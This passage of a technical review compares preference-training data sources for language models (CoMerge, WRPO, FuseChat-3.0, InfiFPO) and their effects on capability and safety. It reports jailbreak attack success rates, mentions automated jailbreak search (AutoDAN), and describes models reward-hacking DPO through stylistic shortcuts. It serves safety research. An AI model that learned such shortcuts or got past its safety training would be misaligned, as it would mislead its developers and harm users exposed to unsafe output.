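| Mathematics | 0.9810 | 0.9941 | +0.0131 |
| Coding | 1.0048 | 1.0280 | +0.0232 |
| Average | 0.9968 | 0.9497 | −0.0471 |

The average fell below imitation alone (0.9842) and slightly below the tuned Task Arithmetic merge (0.9538), which had no preference training. Instruction following accounts for about three quarters of the drop. Each version ran only once, but the drop is about ten times the expected variation between two runs.

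Zheng and colleagues conclude that CoMerge's gain doesn't come from adding just any rejected response, which the experiment supports well. They also say that the merged model's outputs carry a useful signal about interference. There is a plausible mechanism for this. Expert $i$ differs from the base model only by its own task vector, $\tau_i$, but it differs from the merged model by

$$\theta_i - \theta_{\mathrm{merged}} = 0.6\,\tau_i - 0.4\sum_{j\neq i}\tau_j$$

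Using the merged model's text as the rejected response can therefore train the coefficients to reduce the other four experts' contributions where they interfere. Using the base model's text mostly trains the coefficients to increase expert $i$'s contribution. This is only a rough guide, because a model's text doesn't change in proportion to its weights.

The same results could arise without interference, because the model being trained starts as a merge, already part of the way from the base model to each expert. Suppose one of an expert's habits appears in 20% of the base model's responses, 40% of the merged model's and 60% of the expert's. With the merged model as the reference and $\beta = 1$, the density-ratio formula gives a trained model that shows the habit in 60% of its responses if the merged model wrote the rejected responses, and 80% if the base model did. Overshooting the expert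 is welcome if the habit is getting sums right, but if the habit is adding headings or writing at length, it can break an instruction to give a short, plain answer. That would fit the table, where mathematics and coding improved and instruction following collapsed, but Zheng and colleagues report neither the coefficients nor the response lengths from this run.

Label noise is another possibility. The base model appears to be Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. If it often follows them as well as the expert does, then in many instruction-following pairs the rejected response is as good as the chosen one or better. In coding, by contrast, the tuned merge was already slightly better than the expert, so the base model's code may have been a better choice for the rejected response than the merged model's.

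A more informative control would take the rejected responses from a model made by adding 0.4 times the relevant task vector to the base model. This model would include the expert's changes at the same scale as the merged model, but not the other four experts' changes. If rejecting its outputs worked as well as rejecting the merged model's, interference would explain little of the gain.

### Following the model as it improves

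The merged model that writes CoMerge's rejected responses never changes, although the model in training soon becomes better than it. Zheng and colleagues therefore took a partly finished CoMerge model and built two more sets of pairs. One set prefers the expert's response to the CoMerge model's, much as SPIN prefers a dataset's responses to the current model's. The other prefers the CoMerge model's response to the original merge's. They mixed these with the original pairs in various ratios:

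| Original pairs : expert over CoMerge : CoMerge over merge | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2b |
|---|---|---|
| 8 : 0 : 0 | 0.9706 | 0.9338 |
| 8 : 2 : 0 | 0.9619 | 0.9358 |
| 8 : 0 : 2 | 0.9778 | 0.9230 |
| 8 : 1 : 1 | 0.9733 | 0.9416 |
| 8 : 4 : 0 | not run | 0.9413 |
| 8 : 8 : 0 | not run | 0.9399 |
| 8 : 0 : 4 | 0.9701 | not run |
| 8 : 0 : 8 | 0.9708 | not run |
| 0 : 8 : 0 | not run | 0.8884 |
| 0 : 0 : 8 | 0.9644 | not run |

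The best mixture differed between the two models, adding 0.0072 on Llama and 0.0078 on Gemma. At the same 8 : 2 ratio, pairs with the expert's response chosen over CoMerge's helped Gemma and hurt Llama, while pairs with CoMerge's response chosen over the merge's did the opposite. A developer with a third model would have to run the sweep again.

Both gains are also somewhat optimistic, because each comes from the best of five mixtures, chosen on the same benchmark used to measure the gain. On Llama, even if no mixture had a real effect, variation across training seeds would put the best of five about 0.004 above the average of the original runs. The Llama gain also disappears when the share of new pairs doubles, so it looks like luck. The Gemma gain is more convincing because all four mixtures containing pairs that prefer the expert to CoMerge beat the original data.

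Without the original pairs, both models got worse, and Gemma lost 0.0454. Gemma's rejected responses then came from a better model than the original merge, so they were probably closer in quality to the chosen ones, and more of them were probably as good or better. Rejected responses should resemble what the model would write, but they also have to be worse than the chosen ones often enough for the model to learn from the difference.

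### When the chosen response comes from an unrelated model

CoMerge's merged model contains part of each expert, so it probably assigns fairly high probability to the expert's text. An unrelated model's text can be far less probable. For example, if a model gives the tokens of its own 500-token response an average (geometric mean) probability of 0.8, and those of another model's 500-token response 0.5, the log-probabilities of the full responses are about −112 and −347. If DPO raises the second by 5, the reward is substantial, but the second is still about 230 below the first. The model has learned to distinguish the two sources without becoming noticeably more likely to generate text like the better one's.

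*Weighted-Reward Preference Optimization for Implicit Model Fusion* (Yang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs whose chosen responses came from other models. Ten open models, with 9 to 236 billion parameters, answered prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward model ArmoRM picked the best of these answers as the chosen response, and Llama wrote the rejected one. Llama assigned clearly different log-probabilities to the chosen and rejected responses, and DPO changed the gap only slightly. The resulting model did worse than one trained on pairs written entirely by Llama.

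Their method, WRPO, uses three responses to each prompt: the best answer from the ten source models, $y_s$, and the best and worst of five answers from the model in training, $y_t$ and $y_l$. With $r(y) = \beta\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ as in DPO, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WRPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\alpha\, r(y_s) + (1-\alpha)\, r(y_t) - r(y_l)\big)$$

The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0 and rises steadily, so training begins with only the model's own responses. Yang and colleagues describe this as a gradual shift towards the source models, but in their main experiment $\alpha$ stops at 0.1, so the source model's response gets at most a tenth of the weight on the chosen side.

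Llama was first trained with SFT on a third of the data to bring it closer to the source models, then with WRPO on the rest. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 demanding technical requests. Like AlpacaEval 2, it uses a language model as the judge.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Six leaderboard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.0% | 20.6% | 68.0 |
| After SFT on source responses | 27.2% | 24.7% | 63.5 |
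| Then DPO on its own responses | 50.7% | 40.2% | 67.2 |
| Or WRPO | 55.9% | 46.2% | 69.1 |

Most of the improvement on the two judged tests came from preference training on the model's own responses. The source models' responses added 5 or 6 points. SFT did little to improve the judged scores and considerably lowered scores elsewhere. For instance, it reduced the score on the GSM8K arithmetic problems from 75.2 to 62.8, and WRPO brought it back only to 71.6.

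WRPO relies only partly on which model wrote each response. It assumes that the source models' best answer beats Llama's worst, but it uses ArmoRM to select all three responses. Labelling every source response as better than every Llama response would produce noisier pairs, and Yang and colleagues didn't test that.

### Taking both responses from one model

A further drawback of pairs from two writers is that the responses also differ in style. The same group dropped such pairs in its next method, *FuseChat-3.0* (Yang, Wan and colleagues, 2025), and took both responses in each pair from the same source model. The group argued that this removes the bias a reward model introduces when it compares answers in different styles, and makes it harder for training to exploit that bias.

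Four source models with 27 to 123 billion parameters generated the responses. For general instructions, each model wrote five responses to a prompt, and ArmoRM scored them. The best-scoring response became the chosen one, and the worst-scoring response from the same model became the rejected one. The dataset included only pairs whose scores differed by 0.01 to 0.1, to avoid near-ties and extreme gaps. For mathematics, the chosen response had to reach the right answer and the rejected one a wrong answer. For code, the chosen response had to pass the tests and the rejected one had to fail them.

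This comes close to the ideal that follows from Won and colleagues' formula, in which the rejected source makes more mistakes than the chosen one but otherwise writes the same way. However, developers can't label responses by source when one model wrote both, so they need a reward model, an answer key or a set of tests to identify the better one. Scoring the responses this way can reintroduce some bias. If ArmoRM favors long answers, for example, the best of five will tend to be longer than the worst of five, even when one model wrote them all. A common remedy, dividing each response's log-ratio by its length, raised the average for the 8B Llama model from 46.2 to 47.3.

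All five models that Yang and colleagues trained this way improved. Three of them show how uneven the gains were:

| Model | Before | After SFT | After DPO | Share of total gain from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 40.5 | 43.2 | 47.3 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 43.9 | 44.7 | 48.2 | 69% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.0 | 48.9 | 52.9 | about all |

These are averages over 14 benchmarks. For Qwen, the other twelve benchmarks together show almost no net change. An AI judge rated the models much higher after the method was applied, but the benefits for knowledge, mathematics and code were smaller and less reliable.

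It isn't clear how much of this comes from taking both responses in a pair from the same model. Yang and colleagues find that their 8B Llama model scores 7.1 points higher than the 8B Tülu 3 model, which was trained on pairs of responses from different models. But the two also differ in source models, prompts, labels and training stages, and Yang and colleagues started from a finished chat model. Nobody seems to have built two datasets from the same responses, one with each pair drawn from a single model and the other with each pair drawn from different models, and trained the same model on each.

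### Changing the reference model instead

Another way to handle unfamiliar responses is to leave the pairs alone and change the reference model that DPO measures them against. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *InfiFPO*, point out that WRPO learns from the text that source models write but ignores how probable they find it. Their method puts the source models' own probabilities in the place of the reference model:

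$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{fused}}(y\mid x)}$$

For each response, $\pi_{\mathrm{fused}}$ is the probability given by whichever source model differs most from the model in training. If the sources favour the chosen response more strongly than the model in training does, the pair gets extra weight. Because the method works with whole responses, the models can use different tokenizers, provided each log-probability is divided by the number of tokens.

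A source model can also be wrong about a pair. Gu and colleagues therefore keep $\pi_{\mathrm{fused}}$ at or above the starting model's probability for a chosen response and at or below it for a rejected one. With neither this limit nor the division by length, the method lowered the average score of Phi-4, the 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model they trained, from 79.95 to 79.51.

With both in place, Phi-4 reached 83.33 over 11 benchmarks. SFT alone gave 81.57, SFT followed by DPO gave 82.67 and SFT followed by WRPO gave 82.80. More than half of InfiFPO's lead over DPO comes from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. WRPO led DPO by only 0.13 points here, compared with 5.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 in the original experiments. The two comparisons aren't equivalent, because DPO here could also learn from the source models' responses.

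InfiFPO depends on a reward model even more than WRPO does. Five source models and Phi-4 all answer the prompts, and the response the reward model scores highest becomes the chosen one and the lowest the rejected one, regardless of which model produced them. Using a different reference model doesn't require selecting pairs this way. A developer could combine it with source labels, for example by using each CoMerge expert as the reference in its own domain, but the label noise would remain.

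### When the chosen response becomes less probable too

Choosing a rejected response close to the chosen one has a risk of its own. DPO can lower its loss while making both responses less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement, because the lost probability has to go to other responses. In this invented example, a model should prefer "No" to "Never", and the only other answer is "Yes":

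| | Before training | If "No" gains | If both lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Yes | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| DPO loss (β = 0.1) | 0.693 | 0.605 | 0.564 |

The last column has the lowest loss, although the model now usually gives the opposite of the answer it was supposed to learn. "No" has fallen to two fifths of its old probability, but "Never" has fallen to a fortieth, so the margin has still grown.

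Razin and colleagues produced this effect in real models by training on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to variants such as a lower-case "yes". They call a shift in probability harmless if the responses that gain are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

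Their explanation lies in how a model represents words. It scores each possible next word by multiplying the word's vector $W_z$ with its current internal state. Preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ moves that state towards $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, so the score of any word $z$ changes in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\rangle$$

Suppose each vector is a single number, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the difference is $-1-(-2) = +1$. Going from a strong negative to a milder one is a move in the positive direction, so one step changes the score of "Never" by −2, "No" by −1 and "Yes" by +1.

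For longer responses, they add up the model's internal states over all the tokens of each response, giving $H_w$ and $H_l$, and measure similarity by

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly, and such pairs cause most of the displacement. For example, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals reduced its refusal rate on unsafe requests from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing high-scoring pairs prevented this and worked better than adding an SFT term on the chosen response.

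More recent work mostly supports the link between similar pairs and chosen responses losing probability. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that chosen responses lose probability on test data as well as training data. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reviews several studies that attribute this drop to similar pairs, though they measure similarity in different ways. It also notes that DPO has tended to harm performance in mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct and lost probability is likely to go to wrong ones.

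*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a different condition. One step of DPO makes a response more probable if it wins its comparisons more often than the model currently predicts, and less probable if it wins less often. The plain but correct answer in the earlier three-response example lost probability because it is chosen in only two of every seven appearances, while the model at first predicts one in two.

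However, a falling reward for chosen responses doesn't always mean displacement. In the vision-language experiments of *ACPO* (2026), the reward of chosen responses under DPO rose early in training and then declined to about +2, while the reward of rejected responses fell to −25. The paper treats the decline as displacement, but a reward of +2 means that the chosen responses were still more probable than under the reference model, so the decline doesn't meet Razin and colleagues' definition, which compares the start of training with the end. Over 90% of the margin came from pushing the rejected responses down.

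Several remedies change the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) works out which DPO-type losses have ideal solutions that avoid displacement, and tests a new one, SQUAREDPO. SQUAREDPO reduced displacement and was competitive with DPO on standard benchmarks, but the main tests cover one model and one dataset. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), chosen responses lost little probability when the loss included an SFT term, but there was no run without the term. The same paper cites a 2026 study by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants did significantly better than the original, which is a reason to look at the pairs before replacing the loss.

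CoMerge seems vulnerable to displacement, since a merged model and its expert often write similar responses. Having so few coefficients may offer some protection, because adjusting them can't easily raise the probability of text that none of the experts would write. Zheng and colleagues don't report how the probability of the chosen responses changed, though this would be easy to measure.

### Better chosen responses or the model's own

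Developers often have to choose between excellent responses from another model and ordinary ones from the model in training. The most direct evidence comes from Yang and colleagues' tests of WRPO, in which they removed one of the two chosen responses at a time. The figures are the losses in AlpacaEval 2 win rate compared with using both:

| Chosen response | Without SFT first | After SFT on source responses |
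|---|---|---|
| Source models' only | −25.8 points | −6.3 points |
| Model's own only | −3.5 points | −5.2 points |

Without SFT, the model's own responses were better by 22.3 points, even though the reward model had picked the other responses as the best from ten models, most of them much larger. After SFT, the difference was 1.1 points, too small to mean much on 805 prompts. So familiarity seems to matter more than quality until the model has learned to write somewhat like the source. After that, the two kinds of response are about equally useful, and each adds something the other lacks.

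FuseChat-3.0 fits this account. None of its responses came from the model in training, but DPO still added about 4 points to the 8B Llama model after SFT on responses from the same sources. The drawback is that SFT can make the model worse at some tasks, as it did with arithmetic for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the WRPO experiments.

The quality of the source responses still matters. When Yang and colleagues replaced the top-ranked source responses with the second-ranked ones, the win rate fell from 55.9% to 53.7%. With only one source model, Gemma-2-27B, it was 48.9%, below the 50.7% that DPO reached in the main experiment using only the model's own responses. These effects are small compared with the 22-point penalty for unfamiliar text, and they agree with Geng and colleagues' finding that better chosen responses add little once they reach the trained model's level. The harm from their 72B-over-32B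 pairs may be another case of responses too far from what the model would write.

All these comparisons measure capability, mostly on one judged benchmark, so they don't show whether the model's own outputs are also the better choice for safety. Using the model's own outputs also leaves few options for a developer who wants to label responses purely by source, because the same model writes both the best and worst responses. The closest substitute is to have the model in training write only the rejected response and a related but better model write the chosen one, as CoMerge nearly does.

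## Effects on safety

The most direct comparison suggests that a model's own outputs also make the best safety data. Models trained to prefer a stronger model's responses to their own complied fully with more than half of a set of harmful requests, while models trained on their own responses, ranked by a reward model, complied with about one in seven. But the first group's pairs were labelled by source and the second group's by a reward model, so the gap may not be due only to which model wrote the responses. Labelling by source has made models safer in other experiments, including CoMerge.

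### Comparing sources of safety data

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They first ran SFT on each model with 50,000 examples from UltraFeedback and 50,000 from the SafeRLHF safety dataset. They then built seven sets of preference pairs from the same 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts and ran DPO on each set.

Three of the sets label responses by source. The rejected response is always the model's own, and the chosen one comes from GPT-4o, a larger open model, or SafeRLHF, where people had picked it over an alternative. In three other sets, a reward model picks the best and worst responses from a pool. The pool contains the model's own responses, those of all six models, or those of all six plus GPT-4o and four larger models. The last set keeps SafeRLHF's original pairs and human labels.

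To measure safety, they gave each trained model the first 100 requests in AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions. One of them asks for a script to exploit vulnerabilities in software. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 (least harmful) to 5, and the attack success rate is the share rated 5. A cruder keyword measure looks for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. The averages here are calculated from the published rates for the six models:

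| Chosen and rejected responses | Label from | Attack success, average | Lowest and highest | Keyword measure, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF's chosen response over the model's own | source | 56.5% | 31–69% | 85.7% |
| Larger model over the model's own | source | 54.8% | 33–69% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o over the model's own | source | 53.8% | 30–66% | 77.3% |
| Best over worst from six similar models | reward model | 28.3% | 3–45% | 63.2% |
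| SafeRLHF's original pairs | people | 25.7% | 4–41% | 73.7% |
| Best over worst from all 11 models | reward model | 22.2% | 4–39% | 36.3% |
| Best over worst of the model's own | reward model | 14.3% | 1–29% | 54.2% |

Training on pairs written entirely by the model being trained gave the lowest attack success rate for all six models. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with 10,000 prompts from HH-RLHF, a human preference dataset. They conclude that models learn safety best from their own outputs.

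The largest difference in the table is between source labels and judged labels. For all six models, the three source-labelled sets each did worse than all four judged sets. When a reward model chose the labels, using each model's own responses instead of those of all 11 models lowered the attack success rate by about 8 points on average, but by only 2 or 3 points for three of the models. Each rate is based on 100 test prompts, so its standard error is up to 5 points. Wang and colleagues also describe a variant that pairs GPT-4o's responses with the model's own and lets the reward model choose the label. This would be a useful comparison, but their full table of safety results doesn't include it.

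The keyword measure also gives a different winner, with data from the pool of 11 models producing the lowest attack success rate, or tying for it, in all six trained models. Keywords are a poor guide to harm because a harmless answer without a stock apology counts as a successful attack. For one Mistral model trained on SafeRLHF's original pairs, the attack success rate is 90% by keywords and 4% by GPT-4o's scores. GPT-4o's average harmfulness scores are also lowest for all six models when they are trained on their own responses, so the ranking doesn't depend on counting only scores of 5, though it does depend on a single AI judge.

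Two further results would make the findings easier to interpret. The attack success rate after SFT and before DPO would show whether the source labels made the models less safe or simply failed to make them much safer. The rate of needless refusals is also needed, because a model that refused every request would have a perfect score on this test.

Wang and colleagues trained separate copies of the models on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, varying the source of the responses, and tested them on five general benchmarks. The choice of source changed each model's average score by no more than 2 points, but scores on individual benchmarks could differ more. One Mistral model trained to prefer GPT-4o's responses to its own scored 37% on MMLU, compared with 47% for the copy trained on UltraFeedback's original pairs. It scored 50% on TruthfulQA, compared with the other copy's 39%, which offset the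 loss.

### Style as a shortcut

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor safety results to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few training steps. The loss fell slowly and stayed fairly high when the model's own responses were used as both the chosen and rejected responses.

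If GPT-4o's writing is easy to recognise, the loss should drop quickly. At a loss of 0.01, a pair has only about one fiftieth of its original influence on training, so the model can learn very little from it about when to refuse.

Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each dataset to measure how easily chosen and rejected responses can be told apart. The classifier scores a response by adding up its weighted features, with a target of 1 for chosen responses and 0 for rejected ones. When the dataset paired GPT-4o's responses with the model's own, the scores clustered at 1 and 0 with almost no overlap. The scores overlapped considerably when both responses came from the model itself.

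Across all the models and datasets, safety was best when the classifier was moderately successful at separating the two responses in a pair. When separation was very easy, attack success rates were high, which is consistent with a stylistic shortcut. Safety was also somewhat worse when separation was very hard, perhaps because the two responses hardly differed in safety or the labels contradicted one another.

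This pattern is a correlation across datasets that also differ in their writers, labels and quality. Easy separation can also reflect a difference in safety rather than style. If every chosen response were a refusal and every rejected one gave instructions for a crime, a classifier would separate them perfectly, and that difference is exactly what a developer wants the model to learn. A better test would compare only equally safe responses, such as GPT-4o's refusals and the model's own. A classifier that still separated those would have to be using something other than safety.

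Wang and colleagues looked for the cue and didn't find it. Their baseline, pairs that prefer SafeRLHF's chosen responses to the model's own, gave an attack success rate of 51%. Matching the average length of the two sides gave 49%. Removing formatting such as list symbols and speaker names gave 60%, and keeping only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt gave 53%. With 100 prompts, none of these rates is clearly different from the baseline. They suspect subtler differences, but they don't report whether the classifier could still separate the two sides after each change. If it could, the shortcut may still have been available.

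### Separating style from unfamiliar text

The other leading explanation is distribution mismatch. As in the WRPO experiments, the chosen responses may be too unfamiliar for the model to learn much from them, even if no stylistic shortcut exists.

Two experiments could separate the shortcut and mismatch explanations, provided the same reward model labelled all the pairs. In the first, GPT-4o would write both responses, so the text would be unfamiliar to the model being trained, but authorship would give no clue to the label. In the second, the model being trained would write both responses, and the developer would add the same harmless sentence to every chosen one, so the text would be familiar but contain an obvious cue. The second experiment should produce the less safe model if shortcuts are the main problem, and the first should if mismatch is.

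The published results contain a rough version of the first experiment. SafeRLHF's chosen responses were paired either with their original rejected responses or with the model's own responses as the rejected ones. The average attack success rate was 25.7% with the original pairs and 56.5% with the model's own responses. Unfamiliar chosen text can't explain this increase, because the chosen responses were the same in both cases. The model learning a shortcut could explain it, and so could wrong labels. When both of the original responses were harmful, people still had to choose one, and after SFT on safety data the model's own response may often have been safer than the one they chose.

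Mismatch may still account for some of the remaining gap between SafeRLHF's original pairs and the model's own. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), on a family of models with 1.9 billion parameters, attributes a different safety problem to mismatch. The models' developers compared refusals written by people with refusals the model wrote when a system prompt told it to refuse, using each as the chosen responses to unsafe requests. The human refusals had high perplexity, meaning that the model assigned them low probability. Training on them made the model refuse too often and forget other abilities, while training on its own refusals caused neither problem. The report gives no figures for this comparison.

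Excessive refusal is the opposite of the problem Wang and colleagues saw, but the remedy is the same. The second method also needs no judge, because the instruction determines which response is chosen. It is as convenient as using source labels but needs only one source of responses. Since one response is a refusal, the two are probably still easy to tell apart. This is another reason to doubt that separability is harmful in itself.

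Developers who use a judge can control some of the cues directly. For the safety pairs in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), each model wrote four responses to a prompt, and a larger open model scored their safety from 1 to 5. The chosen response had to score above 3 and at least one point higher than the rejected one. The developers also dropped any pair in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This excludes pairs such as a one-line refusal and a page of harmful instructions, from which the model could learn only to be brief.

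### When source labels improve safety

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025), in *QA-LIGN*, used source labels as a baseline for a different training method, and the baseline worked fairly well. They started from an "uncensored" version of Llama-3.1-8B, which someone had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. For 1,600 harmful prompts, they preferred the response of Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to that of the uncensored model. After 800 steps of DPO, the attack success rate had fallen on all 13 of their safety tests:

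| Test | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 91.2% | 56.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 78.3% | 25.8% |
| HarmBench, direct requests | 80.3% | 49.7% |
| HarmBench, AutoDAN attacks | 92.7% | 80.3% |

AutoDAN searches automatically for wording that gets past a model's defences, and against these attacks the training helped least.

The AdvBench result after training is close to Wang and colleagues' result with source labels, though the judges and prompts differ, so the match may be a coincidence. The missing starting point matters because a model that still complies with 56% of harmful requests is unsafe by most standards, yet this one had improved by 35 points.

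Needless refusals rose slightly, from an average of 5.0% before training to 6.5% after it, on two sets of harmless prompts. On one of them, OR-Bench, which is designed to provoke needless refusals, the chosen model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, refused 18.7% of prompts, while the trained model refused 2.7%. The trained model had therefore picked up some of the chosen model's caution on harmful requests without most of its excess caution, even though every training prompt was harmful. This balance depends on the settings, and Dineen and colleagues note that smaller batches may make the model safer but less helpful with innocent requests.

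One plausible reason for the improvement is that the preference data came from a model with safety training and a related model that had lost it. The most consistent difference between them was probably their willingness to comply with harmful requests, whereas GPT-4o differs from a 7-billion-parameter model in many more ways.

### CoMerge's safety score

CoMerge's safety result is better still. With Llama-3.1-8B, its normalised safety score was 1.0340, above the level of the safety expert that wrote the chosen responses to the safety prompts. The smaller models didn't reach their experts' level:

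| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Arithmetic, tuned | 0.9917 | 0.9666 | 0.8970 |
| Imitation only | 1.0264 | not run | not run |
| CoMerge | 1.0340 | 0.9800 | 0.8997 |
| Full-parameter DPO | 1.0085 | 0.9779 | 0.8870 |

On Gemma, CoMerge was also well behind Localize-and-Stitch, which scored 0.9613 for safety but had a much lower average over all five domains.

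The score combines four benchmarks. WildGuardTest measures how often a model's responses are harmful, while HarmBench and DoAnythingNow measure how often attacks succeed. Zheng and colleagues subtract each of these rates from 1 so that higher is better. XSTest is scored by overall accuracy on a mix of unsafe requests and harmless ones that sound unsafe, so a model that refuses everything does badly on it.

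XSTest makes the score more informative than an attack success rate alone, but it counts for only a quarter of the score. Suppose the safety expert scores 90% on all four benchmarks and half of XSTest's prompts are harmless. A model that refused every request would then score 1.11 on three benchmarks and 0.56 on XSTest, for an average of 0.97. Zheng and colleagues publish only the combined score, so 1.0340 could reflect better judgement about what to refuse, or more refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, with a small loss on XSTest.

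Imitating the experts accounts for most of CoMerge's lead over tuned Task Arithmetic (0.0347 of 0.0423). Adding the rejected responses contributed the other 0.0076, based on one run of each version. The shortcut that Wang and colleagues describe depends on contrasting chosen and rejected responses, so CoMerge's headline score is weaker evidence against it than it first appears. Still, adding the contrast didn't cause the damage one might have feared.

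There are several possible reasons for this, none of them tested. One is that the expert and the merged model may write more alike than GPT-4o and a small model do, because they share a base and the merged model already contains part of the expert's weight changes. Belonging to the same model family doesn't seem to be enough, since Wang and colleagues' larger models came from the same families as the ones they trained. Zheng and colleagues didn't measure how easily the two responses in CoMerge's pairs can be told apart. Training a classifier on the 1,000 safety pairs would take little compute, and if it separated the responses easily, that would count against this explanation.

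CoMerge can adjust only 1,445 coefficients, which limits how precisely it can learn a stylistic cue. Full-parameter DPO trained on the same pairs without this limit, and its safety score was still higher than tuned Task Arithmetic's on both Llama models. The limit may therefore explain why CoMerge did better than full-parameter DPO, but not why safety didn't collapse under either method.

A third possibility is that CoMerge's source labels were more accurate about safety. Its chosen responses to the safety prompts came from a model fine-tuned for safety, whereas Wang and colleagues took theirs from models that were stronger overall. CoMerge also started from a safer model, because its base model had already been through Meta's post-training. The tests also differ, and a score relative to an expert can't be converted into an attack success rate without knowing how safe the expert was.

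### More capable but easier to jailbreak

Preference data that isn't mainly about safety can change safety as well. Geng and colleagues tested their Tülu models on six safety benchmarks. Three measure whether a model refuses unsafe requests, and three measure resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Higher is better throughout, and the last column subtracts the rejected model's own resistance to jailbreaks from the chosen model's:

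| Preference data | Capability | Refusal | Jailbreak resistance | Chosen model minus rejected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 96.2 | 90.1 | n/a |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 96.1 | 89.2 | +4.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B over 1B | 61.1 | 96.5 | 82.0 | +6.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | 95.6 | 79.1 | n/a |
| Qwen-2.5-3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 96.3 | 74.7 | −13.5 |

Refusal hardly changed, but jailbreak resistance fell with all four datasets. The more a dataset improved capability, the more jailbreak resistance fell, although four datasets are too few to establish a trade-off.

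Geng and colleagues suggest that training on pairs that prefer Qwen-2.5-3B's responses over Qwen-2.5-1.5B's harmed safety the most because the 3B model is itself easier to jailbreak. On DoAnythingNow, where higher scores are safer, the 3B model scored 49.0 and the 1.5B model 77.7. Training on these pairs lowered Tülu's score from 87.7 to 62.3. This fits the idea that a model learns the differences between the two sources of its preference data, including those where the preferred source is worse.

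Llama-3.2-3B resists jailbreaks better than the 1B model, yet training Tülu to prefer the 3B model's responses lowered Tülu's safety score by 8.1 points. The original Tülu 3 data, labeled by GPT-4o, lowered it by 11.0 points. Geng and colleagues therefore suspect the prompts, which all four datasets share. If few of them are jailbreaks, the pairs can reward detailed, cooperative answers without showing when cooperation is a mistake.

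The same training made Tülu more truthful, raising its TruthfulQA score from 46.8 to between 52.1 and 57.7 with the three pairs of small models. In Wang and colleagues' runs on general prompts, preferring GPT-4o's responses also gave higher TruthfulQA scores than ranking the model's own responses, by 4 to 11 points for all six models. But when they applied the same method to safety prompts, it was among the worst for resisting harmful requests. XSTest scores didn't fall in any of Geng and colleagues' runs, so there is no sign that needless refusals increased. A developer who checked only truthfulness and plain refusals would have concluded that all these datasets were safe to use.

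### When the expert is at fault

Source labels don't show whether an expert's response is unsafe or biased. Training can strengthen or weaken a fault depending on how often the expert shows it compared with the rejected source. Suppose a merged model gives stereotyped answers to 5% of questions about people and its expert does so for 10%. With $\beta = 0.5$ and the merged model as the reference, the ideal DPO solution gives such answers about 19% of the time, more often than either source. If both sources give them equally often, the preference pairs don't teach the model to avoid them.

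Before training, developers therefore need to check both sources with tests that target particular faults. Qwen-2.5-3B refused more plainly unsafe requests than the 1.5B model (an average of 87.4 versus 82.1), so a developer who tested only refusals would have concluded that it was the safer source.

In CoMerge, experts in other domains write four fifths of the chosen responses, and their training may have weakened the safeguards they inherited from the base model. If a coding prompt asks for something harmful and the coding expert complies where the merged model refuses, the compliant response is labelled as preferred. Zheng and colleagues warn that merged models can inherit biases, hallucinations and unsafe behaviour from both the base model and the experts, and they recommend safety tests specific to the intended use before deployment.
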